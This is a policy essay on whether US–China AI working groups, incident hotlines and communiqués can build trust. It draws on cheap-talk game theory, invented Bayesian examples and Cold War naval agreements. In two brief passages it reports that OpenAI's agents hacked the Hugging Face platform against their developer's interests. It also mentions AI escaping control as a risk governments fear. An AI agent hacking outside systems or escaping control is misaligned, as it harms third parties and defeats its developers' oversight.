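# Can Working Groups and Communiqués Build Trust Between Rival AI Powers Without False Confidence?

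## What the channels are, and what reliability means

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), covers both in three sentences and does not let either country inspect the other's AI systems. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents the channel would be used for.

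Since the Cold War, rival governments have used such contacts to manage weapons and forces that neither side would give up. Supporters expect the contacts to prevent misunderstandings and help in a crisis. Critics fear that leaders will assume a danger is under control because a channel exists to address it. Both may be right about different instruments, since a joint statement, an emergency telephone line and a treaty with inspectors serve very different purposes.

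### The instruments

A communiqué is a public statement that governments issue after a meeting, usually without legal force. In November 2026, for example, the US, Russian and Chinese presidents declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won", according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). Officials can quote such a statement later, at home as much as abroad. CNAS, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *AI and International Stability* (2021) that a ministry's own staff can cite published principles when they argue for safer practice. But a communiqué provides no way to check whether the signatories act on it. CNAS added that a government whose conduct plainly contradicts its words can damage the norm as well as its own credibility.

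A readout is one side's account of a meeting, and it shows what that government wants known. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two sides' accounts of the summit and concludes that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Omissions can also be informative. The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* notes that the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks.

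Matching readouts from both governments are fair evidence that they agreed on something. A readout from only one government is weaker evidence, and one official's remark about what both sides promised is weaker still. For example, in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

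A working group is a standing body of officials from two or more governments who meet repeatedly on one subject. The US–China Board of Trade, which The Federal listed among the results of the May summit, is roughly this type of body. Officials who expect to meet again can ask routine technical questions, correct a mistake from the last meeting and find out who makes the decisions in the other government. CNAS saw similar advantages in private talks between militaries, which allow more back-and-forth than public messages and often involve less pressure to save face. A working group can draft an agreement, but it cannot make leaders adopt one. Its members also learn about the other country's programmes mostly from what their counterparts choose to tell them.

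A hotline is a direct line between leaders or commanders for use in an emergency. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the best-known one in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline can save hours when one side needs to explain a false alarm or an accident, but it cannot ensure that anyone answers or tells the truth. For computer networks, a UN expert group made the more modest recommendation that each state name both policy and technical contacts for serious incidents. Naming both makes sense because the engineer who understands a fault seldom has the authority to recall a ship.

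Hotlines are a type of confidence-building measure, a step that aims to reduce the fear of surprise without limiting weapons. Other types include notification and observation. For example, a government might invite a rival's officers to watch a military exercise so that they do not mistake it for the start of an attack. Some measures restrict behaviour, such as how rival navies manoeuvre near each other, but they do not require either side to give up ships or guns. For this reason, CNAS distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control, in which states agree to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons.

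Confidence-building measures are often voluntary and easier than treaties to change or discard, according to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. Governments unwilling to stake their full credibility on a treaty may therefore join, and for the same reason they can leave when the measure becomes inconvenient. In the UN General Assembly's *Review of the implementation of the recommendations and decisions* (1988), member states endorsed guidelines for confidence-building measures. The UN commission behind those guidelines had warned that the measures must not replace disarmament or draw attention away from it.

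Experts and former officials also meet without speaking for their governments, in what diplomats call unofficial or Track II dialogue. Academics from different countries were already holding such talks on military AI when CNAS published its paper in 2021. Participants can explore ideas that no minister could discuss, and some later bring what they learned into government. The talks carry little risk because they commit nobody to anything, but CNAS recognised that this also limits their benefits.

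A verified treaty is the most demanding channel because its members accept both legal obligations and checks on whether they meet them. The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for instance, required members to exchange data on their forces and let them send inspectors to check the data. Such verification covers only what the treaty specifies. Inspectors who count tanks at a declared base learn nothing about a government's secret plans. Shoker and colleagues wrote that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require too much transparency about their capabilities, which partly explains why weaker channels are popular.

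### Trust, predictability and verified knowledge

Suppose a rival promises that human crews will always control its missile launches. Trust is only one of at least three ways a government could come to expect the rival to keep this promise.

A government trusts a rival's promise if it takes a risk on it, for example by standing down some of the bombers it keeps on alert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who trusts must accept some vulnerability, at least to the other's failure to do what they are depended on to do, and someone who deserves trust is both competent and willing. Annette Baier's *Trust* describes a readiness to remain within another's power, based on a belief in their goodwill and competence. Philosophers disagree about how much the other's motive matters, but for dealings between governments it is enough to define trust as accepting a risk in the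 expectation that the other side will act as hoped, whatever its reasons. By this definition, a government that keeps every bomber on alert has not trusted its rival, even if their meetings were friendly.

The government might instead work out that the rival's generals guard their authority jealously and would never hand it to a machine. It would then find the rival predictable without relying on its goodwill. A government can also be very confident that a rival will keep spying. Much of what diplomats call trust-building aims at predictability. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), an analysis of the May summit, the Heritage Foundation expected future US–China engagement to manage tensions, test commitments and limit risks while the core conflicts remained unresolved. That is a worthwhile aim, and governments can pursue it without liking each other.

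Finally, the government's own inspectors might watch the launch crews at work. The government would then have verified knowledge, which rests on inspection, sensors or records and would hold even if the rival's leaders habitually lied. This knowledge covers less than the promise, which applied at all times, because the inspectors saw only particular crews at particular sites on the days of their visit.

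Inspection and trust conflict to some degree. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that the more someone monitors another person, the less they trust that person, though perhaps only beyond a certain threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats this as an open question. If the suggestion is right, verification reduces the need for trust more than it builds trust, and a government that asks for inspections is declining to make itself vulnerable to the other side. Diplomats on the other side sometimes take the request as an insult, correctly understanding it as a refusal to trust them.

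### The word, the channel and the system

A government that makes an agreement about AI with a rival depends on the rival's word, the channel between them and the AI system the promise covers. The rival's word is reliable if its leaders mean what they promise and give orders to match. The channel is reliable if, in a crisis, it reaches someone with the authority to act before it is too late. The system is reliable if it does what its owners intend.

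Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, share a strait. Belmar runs patrol boats steered by AI. Its government promises to keep the boats ten miles from Arden's coast, and the two navies set up an emergency telephone line.

Suppose the phone line works and Belmar's boats follow their orders exactly, but Belmar lies. Its admirals secretly order the boats inshore to map Arden's minefields. When Arden's duty officer telephones, a Belmar commander answers on the second ring and blames a navigation fault.

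Now suppose Belmar is honest and its boats are sound, but the channel fails. On a foggy night, Arden's radar operators mistake a fishing fleet for Belmar's boats. Arden calls, but the Belmar officer who answers can't discuss positions without permission from the capital, which takes six hours. By then Arden has sent warships against Belmar's boats, which never left their station.

In another case, Belmar means its promise and the telephone line works, but the software misreads a row of buoys and steers a boat into Arden's harbour, where it sinks a ferry. Belmar's commander telephones within minutes and tells the truth, but the passengers have already drowned.

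Arden cannot at first tell the secret order from the software fault, because either one puts a boat inside the ten-mile line. CNAS raised this problem in 2021, asking whether a country should read an autonomous system's attack on its forces as a deliberate signal or an accident. Arden's quickest way to find out is to call Belmar, but a call only gives it Belmar's word again, which cannot settle a doubt about Belmar's honesty. Records from the boat's computer might, if Arden had a right to see them and a way to tell that nobody had altered them.

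It also matters whether the failures are linked. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that Belmar's admirals keep their word on 90 patrols in 100 and that, independently, the software works as intended on 90 in 100. Both hold on 81 patrols in 100. If the telephone line defuses nine in ten of the other 19 cases, about two patrols in 100 end in a clash. But admirals who have broken their word have reasons to leave the telephone unanswered or to lie on it. CNAS noted more generally that dialogue is most difficult where transparency and trust are lacking, which is where both sides need it most. If the line defuses only half of the 19 cases, nine or ten patrols in 100 end in a clash, about five times as many. Test calls made in calm periods would not show Arden the difference.

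### False confidence

False confidence is the belief that a partner, channel or system is more dependable than the evidence warrants. Arden's ministers would be falsely confident if they took a year of prompt answers on the telephone as proof that the boats were staying out, because those answers are evidence about the line, not about the admirals or the software.

Under this definition, we judge a belief by the evidence for it, whatever the outcome. If Arden scrapped its coastal radar because of a communiqué, its ministers were overconfident even if every boat kept its distance for ten years. If its inspectors had examined the boats thoroughly and one strayed because of a fault that no reasonable test would have found, the ministers were unlucky. Too little confidence is also a mistake. If Belmar's commander calls with the truth about the stray boat and nobody in Arden believes it, Arden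 loses a useful warning.

A broken promise differs from false confidence, and it does much less harm if nobody relied on it. Suppose Arden signs the agreement, welcomes it in public and keeps its radar and patrols exactly as before. These precautions are hedges, which a government keeps in case the other side or its systems fail to do what was promised. When the boats come inshore, Arden has lost little beyond some diplomatic effort, and it has learned something about Belmar. A government loses more when it gives something up because it believes the promise. CNAS warned that a country that cut its spending on military AI because it thought its adversaries were following a code of conduct could expose itself if they cheated. CNAS thought this might worry democracies in particular, since their internal procedures often make them more likely to comply with what they sign.

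So a list of violated agreements does not by itself show that anyone was deceived. That also depends on what evidence the leaders had and which hedges they dropped. Cautious public language shows little about whether a government trusts a channel too much. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in November 2026 that the two countries should harbour no illusions about their differences on AI. But a government can have no illusions about a rival's intentions and still overrate a telephone line or a piece of software.

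## The argument for talking and the argument that talk misleads

Few supporters of US–China talks on AI expect the two governments to come to trust each other. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called strategic trust on AI unrealistic and recommended limited technical cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, argued that intense competition makes diplomacy essential, even if the talks are modest at first.

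Few opponents reject talks outright. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, subtitled "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything", welcomes talks but warns against binding agreements. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, would accept talks confined to safety if Washington also tightened its export controls on AI chips. A few politicians are warier. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. But most of the disagreement is about what else governments do once talks begin, and whether they stay vigilant.

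### What supporters expect from contact

Supporters say regular contact gives each government information about the other, teaches officials whom to call, produces shared terms that prevent misreadings, and creates habits that survive bad periods.

Former US officials told Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre described a narrower use for talks. If one military sends an autonomous vessel into contested waters, the other can ask how it will behave and get an explanation before anyone shoots. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that Washington open with a technical briefing on a recent US accident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging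 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A listener learns more from an answer it can check. Arden can watch whether Belmar's vessel behaves as described, even without access to its code, but it can't observe an unreleased AI model in a Belmar laboratory. Talks also give information away. CNAS warned that helping a rival test its military AI properly could make the rival's weapons more effective.

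The choice of delegates matters too. The two governments held only one official round of AI talks before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire recalls that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about export controls. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a less favorable account of the American side, describing technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva. Neither account suggests that Washington learned much about Chinese AI.

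The case for knowing whom to call is easier to make. Before the Moscow–Washington hotline, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner. Lawfare quotes their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as saying he could only pray that the runner would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

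But a contact helps only if that person can act, and on AI there may be no such person. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals: the officials who know most about testing AI models have little power, and the powerful officials can't evaluate a model. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no control over whether a company releases a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director after four days, so any Chinese official who had listed the director as a contact would have needed a new one. Even a counterpart with full authority may decline to answer. *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, an analysis by the former US diplomat Kimmel, reports that China's military did not put through the US defence secretary's call during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

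Shared terms are meant to help when a software fault could be mistaken for an attack, as in Arden's harbour. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren put common definitions of risks and incidents first among the tasks of a standing dialogue.

Two sides can easily agree on a word when each gives it a different meaning. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel points out that such language can refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. In discussing whether to mark drones to show how autonomous they are, CNAS warned that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as an ambiguous one. Who writes the definitions also matters. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously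 optimistic*, said that China would not accept frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

A glossary is therefore poor evidence of shared understanding. A better test would be to give both delegations the same twenty past incidents and see whether they sort them the same way. They could do this in the joint or parallel scenario exercises that Xiao recommends in the same newsletter. Even the word "trust" might mean different things to the two delegations. In Xiao's account, Western security thinking treats trust as something that rules and transparency can build, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition. An American might propose a working group to build trust, and a Chinese official might find the offer premature because there isn't enough trust yet.

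The claim about habits has the most mixed record. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before they need to. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their own quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing as groundwork for serious dialogue. Godek and Elmgren find that US–China dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. This finding is encouraging but slightly circular, because in bad periods a government often stops seeing that value.

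China suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues, as well as climate talks, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel lists earlier pullbacks after a mid-air collision and after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. The Geneva AI channel lapsed without a crisis when the US administration changed, as the Asia Society notes. Unofficial talks seem more durable. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on Edelman's seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security. However, the participants in that dialogue were not the people who would have to take a call in an emergency.

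### How talk could mislead

Opponents reason that promises cost little, that leaders believe them too readily, that precautions then lapse, and that the rival gains time or leverage.

McGuire doubts that Beijing would make strong commitments on AI safety or keep them. He cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' charge that China will use engagement as "performative cover" for complaints about export controls. The contributor allows that this may be true but adds that Beijing has since paid more attention to AI risks. Kimmel thinks both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as filling out a summit document, looking responsible or delaying binding rules.

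The R Street Institute supports its warning with two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934, the other members had spent years planning their fleets around those limits. The Soviet Union secretly built a vast weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The institute expects AI to be harder still to control by treaty, because there is no equivalent of tonnage to count and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it.

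These examples are about binding limits, and the R Street Institute praises the Cold War hotline. Its case against talking therefore depends on the further claim that dialogue drifts into such limits. The naval example is also weak evidence of deception, because Japan gave public notice two years before the limits expired. The other navies may still have been slow to respond. The biological weapons case is a much closer example of false confidence.

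Neither McGuire nor the R Street Institute names a leader who put too much faith in an AI communiqué. Kimmel offers a little indirect evidence about optimism from a poll of seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks. They rated twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought productive dialogue more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll can't establish much, because it covered only thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, and measured hopes for dialogue rather than belief in promises. It also doesn't show which group was right.

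The evidence that precautions lapse is better, although it comes from trade diplomacy. In July 2025 the US bureau in charge of export controls had instructions to avoid tough moves on China so as not to disrupt trade talks, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025). The Standard's *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Washington had shelved a ban on China Telecom's US operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centres. Two sources said that after a trade truce in October 2025, staff who policed foreign technology threats received orders to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it was still using its powers against such threats.

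Nothing in these reports suggests that officials had come to think the Chinese equipment was safe. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, told Reuters that Beijing regards new technology controls as incompatible with stable relations and can retaliate by restricting rare-earth minerals. If she is right, Washington knowingly set its precautions aside to secure a truce and a summit. It could end up as exposed as a government that had been fooled, but better information about China would not have helped.

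Supporters of AI talks sometimes ask for similar restraint. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, to preserve a minimum of confidence. One such pause might be worth it for a useful meeting, but if meetings were regular, another would always be coming up. McGuire puts the US lead in AI at about eight months and thinks tighter controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four, so for him even a short delay is a significant loss.

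Many supporters of dialogue would rather keep AI safety talks separate from export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) defends dialogue but rejects any deal that relaxes chip controls in return for safety promises. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want export controls off the agenda altogether, and McGuire agrees with them on this point. McGuire says nobody could verify an AI agreement today, but under his own alternative he expects a China that is further behind to comply for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. He does not explain how the AI would detect cheating.

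### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such messages can still carry information if the two sides' interests overlap enough.

Suppose one of Belmar's AI systems has an accident, and only Belmar knows how severe it was. The severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Arden wants its response to match the severity. Belmar always wants a response ten points milder, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. If Arden took exact reports at face value, Belmar would understate every accident by ten points. Arden would realise this and stop believing the numbers.

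A cruder code can work. Belmar reports "minor" for accidents below 70 and "grave" for those above. Arden answers each report with the average severity in that range, which is 35 for minor accidents and 85 for grave ones. For an accident of exactly 70, Belmar would like a response of 60, midway between the two. It prefers 35 for anything less severe and 85 for anything more severe, so it has no reason to lie. With three or more grades, it would have a reason to lie. If Belmar wanted responses 25 or more points milder than Arden did, Arden could learn nothing from its reports.

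This is modestly good news for an incident channel, which may need to carry only a few crude messages, such as that an accident is serious and was unintended. It also suggests that rivals will learn more from talking about dangers they both fear than about capabilities each wants to hide. But the same model always has another outcome, in which Arden ignores every report, so Belmar has no reason to send an informative one. A readout may still make such a channel appear to be working well.

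Talk is least useful for establishing sincerity, because governments want their promises believed whether they mean to keep them or break them. To tell which they intend, an observer needs a costly signal, an act requiring a sacrifice that an untrustworthy party would be unwilling to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this idea to reassurance between rivals. The gesture has to demand enough sacrifice to deter a state that plans to exploit the other, but not so much that it also deters a well-meaning state. Kydd counts Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts in Europe among such gestures, because they would have hurt a Soviet government planning to attack.

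Expense alone does not make a signal credible. A lavish summit, for example, costs a dishonest government no more than an honest one. In CNAS's examples, a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath proves that the aircraft carries them, but a label describing a drone's software proves very little, because the drone's owner can write anything on it.

### Interest without trust

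If promises are so hard to believe, governments might look for arrangements that don't depend on them. The Center for American Progress argues that talks on slowing AI development require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that escaped control and caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the term "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. It means that each government would take the safety measures it considers sensible for its own reasons, without making them conditional on what the other does.

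Some existing rules give each side a reason to follow them. If one country announces that its drivers will keep to the right, others on the same road gain by doing the same. CNAS uses this comparison for autonomous vehicles and adds another from the laws of war. An army that refuses to take prisoners hurts itself, because it gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

The reply is persuasive where both governments fear the same thing. McGuire, despite his doubts, accepts that neither wants a terrorist to build a biological weapon with AI. The reply is weaker where a government gains by breaking a rule while others keep it. Early submarines could not follow the old rules for attacking ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which, as CNAS recounts, led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. A pause in AI development would be closer to the submarine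 rules than to the rule of the road, at least while each side thinks it could win by continuing. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September 2026 that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

Self-interest has two other limits. A government that promises only what it would have done anyway has restrained itself very little, although it may still have told its rival something useful about its plans. Developers can also fail to control an AI system even when it is in their interest to do so. OpenAI had strong reasons to prevent its agents from hacking Hugging Face, but they did it anyway.

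### A signature, an inspection and a hedge

A worked example with invented numbers shows how much belief a signature can justify. Arden thinks it equally likely that Belmar is sincere or insincere about a new promise. A sincere Belmar would sign a joint statement with probability 0.95, and an insincere one with probability 0.85, since signing costs it little. Belmar signs. Arden's belief that it is sincere should now be

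0.95 × 0.50 / (0.95 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50) ≈ 0.53.

Then Belmar admits inspectors. A sincere Belmar passes inspection with probability 0.95 and an insincere one with probability 0.30. Out of 100 sincere governments, 95 would have signed and about 90 of those would also pass, compared with 85 and about 26 out of 100 insincere ones. A pass therefore raises Arden's belief that Belmar is sincere to about 0.78.

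Arden has a hedge, perhaps extra patrols, that costs 10 and fully protects it from a loss of 40 if Belmar breaks the promise. The hedge is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one in four.

| What Arden knows | Chance the promise is kept | Expected loss without the hedge | Should Arden pay 10 for the hedge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its first guess | 0.50 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Belmar has signed | 0.53 | 18.9 | Yes |
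| Belmar has signed and passed inspection | 0.78 | 8.8 | No |
| The same, but a sincere Belmar's AI behaves as promised only 90% of the time | 0.70 | 11.9 | Yes |

Suppose Arden's ministers are so pleased with the signing ceremony that their belief jumps to 0.80. They calculate an expected loss of 8 and cancel the patrols to save 10. The true expected loss is 18.9, so cancelling the patrols because of the ceremony leaves Arden about 8.9 worse off. A belief of 0.80 would have been nearly right after a passed inspection.

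In the last row, inspectors have good reason to think Belmar is honest, but its AI fails one time in ten. Arden should then keep paying for its patrols, and it can do so without accusing Belmar of anything.

A refusal to sign would have been stronger evidence for Arden than the signature was. Only 5 in 100 sincere governments would refuse, against 15 in 100 insincere ones, so Arden's belief would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. Arden would need ten signatures like this one, each an independent piece of evidence, before it could safely drop the hedge. Signatures on repeated communiqués would not be independent, because a government that has signed one statement insincerely will probably sign the next.

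These results depend on several assumptions. An insincere Belmar always breaks its promise. The inspection tests Belmar's honesty, not its software. Once Belmar's sincerity is taken into account, the signature has no further bearing on the inspection's result. Arden knows all the probabilities, pays nothing for the inspection and faces the decision only once.

The assumption about insincere governments matters most. If such governments broke their promises only half the time, perhaps for lack of opportunity, and Belmar's software was sound, the expected loss after a signature would be 9.4 and Arden could drop the hedge at once. The hedge's cost of 10 is also uncertain. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) describes US–China competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other less secure. If Arden's patrols frighten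 Belmar into arming, Arden should include that harm in the 10, along with the patrols' fuel and crews.

### Four questions for any channel

Real governments don't know these probabilities, but the record of a past channel can answer four simpler questions.

**Did the channel work when someone needed it?** The answer has to come from actual incidents rather than from test calls or annual meetings.

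If danger falls after a channel opens, the channel may not be the cause, since relations may have improved for other reasons. A channel may also make a bad outcome milder without preventing it. CNAS gives the example of China and India, whose border agreements did not stop deadly clashes in 2020. Both armies generally avoided using firearms, as the agreements required, which probably kept the death toll down.

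**Did anyone believe more than the evidence allowed?** Intelligence assessments, budgets and internal memoranda reveal more about this than speeches do.

It can be hard to tell whether a government dropped a precaution because it believed a rival's promise. A cancelled patrol or a shelved export control is easy to find in the record, but the reason for it may not be. The government might instead have run short of money or, as Washington seems to have done with Chinese telecoms equipment, traded the precaution for something it wanted more.

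## Naval agreements and hotlines: Washington with Moscow and with Beijing

Washington agreed with Moscow on rules for warships and aircraft that meet at sea, and later agreed on similar rules with Beijing. It also set up emergency lines to both capitals. The arrangements with Moscow kept working fairly well through some of the worst years of the Cold War, while those with Beijing have often been out of use in the situations they were meant for.

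### The 1972 agreement with Moscow

In the 1960s the Soviet navy began following American warships across the oceans, and American warships followed Soviet ones. Crews aimed guns at each other and steered across each other's bows. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the US carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet naval commander, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

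The agreement let both fleets keep following each other but regulated how they did so. Captains had to obey the ordinary international rules for avoiding collisions and keep out of the other side's formations. A ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away not to hinder or endanger it. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on merchant ships.

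Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the Americans refused. A fixed limit would have made violations easier to prove, but it would also have kept American crews from watching Soviet ships up close. The two sides settled for a standard of good seamanship, which left room for argument about any particular pass.

The agreement also required captains to signal their intentions with the international code of flags and lights, so that they could understand each other without a common language. The navies later added special signals for military manoeuvres. Each government promised to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

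Each navy sent its complaints to the other through the naval attachés in the two capitals, so a captain's report did not have to become a diplomatic protest first. Once a year, delegations made up largely of naval officers met in Washington or Moscow to review the year's incidents, often with photographs and film. They kept most of this out of the newspapers, so an admiral could admit to the other side that one of his captains had behaved badly without admitting it publicly.

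Another advantage of the rules was that they covered only behaviour the other side could see. If a ship cut across a destroyer's bow, the destroyer's crew would notice, so neither government needed inspectors or had to rely much on the other's word.

### What the incident counts can show

Serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty a year by the early 1980s, according to the usually quoted figures, which come from the American side. John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said in 1985 incidents were far below their level in the 1960s and early 1970s.

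These numbers are weak evidence of the agreement's effect. One navy decided what counted as serious, and Soviet officers had their own list of American offences. The agreement also created a formal way to report incidents, which might have led captains to report more of them, or to settle small ones by signal and report fewer. The count began when the US was fighting in Vietnam and relations with Moscow were poor, but the agreement came in the same week as the first treaty limiting the two sides' nuclear missiles, so better relations might have calmed the two fleets without any rules.

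Two facts make me-too explanations of that kind less convincing.

The agreement probably reduced dangerous behaviour, though nobody can say by how much. The Soviet navy spent more time far from home in the 1970s than in the late 1960s, so the two fleets had more chances to collide. Yet the number of incidents was still low in the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked the improved relations of 1972. The annual reviews also continued, with few interruptions, through that invasion and the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner in 1983.

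The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had its hardest early test in October 1973, when Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria and both superpowers had sent dozens of ships to the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet crews preparing for a possible battle rehearsed attacks on American carriers, even though the agreement forbade it. Neither fleet fired on the other, but other restraints, including fear of nuclear war, may have done more than the agreement to prevent a clash.

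On 12 February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American ones, the cruiser *Yorktown* and the destroyer *Caron*, in the Black Sea off Crimea. The American ships had come within twelve miles of the Soviet coast to assert a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial sea if they do nothing threatening. Soviet law allowed warships such passage only in certain lanes, and there were none in the Black Sea. The Soviet ships warned the Americans by radio before ramming them, and the damage was minor.

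Everyone involved understood what was happening, so better signals could not have helped. The 1972 agreement covered incidents on and over the high seas but did not resolve the dispute over coastal waters. Washington and Moscow settled that dispute in September 1989, when they published a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, and the ramming was not repeated.

### The arrangements with Beijing

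The first US–China counterpart, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, did much less. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea but contained no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. The South China Morning Post notes that the agreement's limits became clear three years later, when a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off Hainan.

In 2014 Washington and Beijing agreed on rules in two memoranda, one on notice of major military activities and the other on behaviour when ships and aircraft meet. The second, with an annex on air encounters added in 2015, has much in common with the 1972 agreement. An article in War on the Rocks notes that both memoranda are non-binding, and that the two governments concluded them in a year when Washington had indicted Chinese military hackers and Beijing had walked out of a working group on cybersecurity.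 Bad relations therefore do not always stop China from making such agreements.

But Washington and Beijing disagree about whether many of the encounters should happen at all. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state a territorial sea of up to twelve nautical miles, and rights over fish, oil and other resources out to two hundred. The United States, which follows most of the convention without having ratified it, holds that foreign forces may sail, fly and gather intelligence anywhere beyond twelve miles. Most maritime powers agree. China argues that military surveillance within two hundred miles threatens its security and abuses those freedoms. The EP-3 was about seventy miles from Hainan when it was hit, well inside the disputed zone.

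This makes a safety review hard to conduct. An American officer wants to discuss how close a Chinese fighter came, while his Chinese counterpart wants to discuss why the American aircraft was there and may see any rule for a safe interception as an admission that the flight was legitimate. The US and Soviet navies had the same quarrel only in a narrow strip of coastal water, where the Soviet ships rammed the American ones.

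The meetings have also been easy to stop. In August 2022, China broke off several dialogues, including the maritime talks, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. High-level military contact stalled until President Biden met Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to CSIS's *Don’t Blink*. The Diplomat (2024) dates the resumption to that December, when the two countries' most senior officers held a video conference. The maritime talks restarted in April 2024. That September, American and Chinese defence officials met in Beijing for a wider annual round, according to a U.S. Indo-Pacific Command readout. Two months later, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called the refusal the first breakdown in a year.

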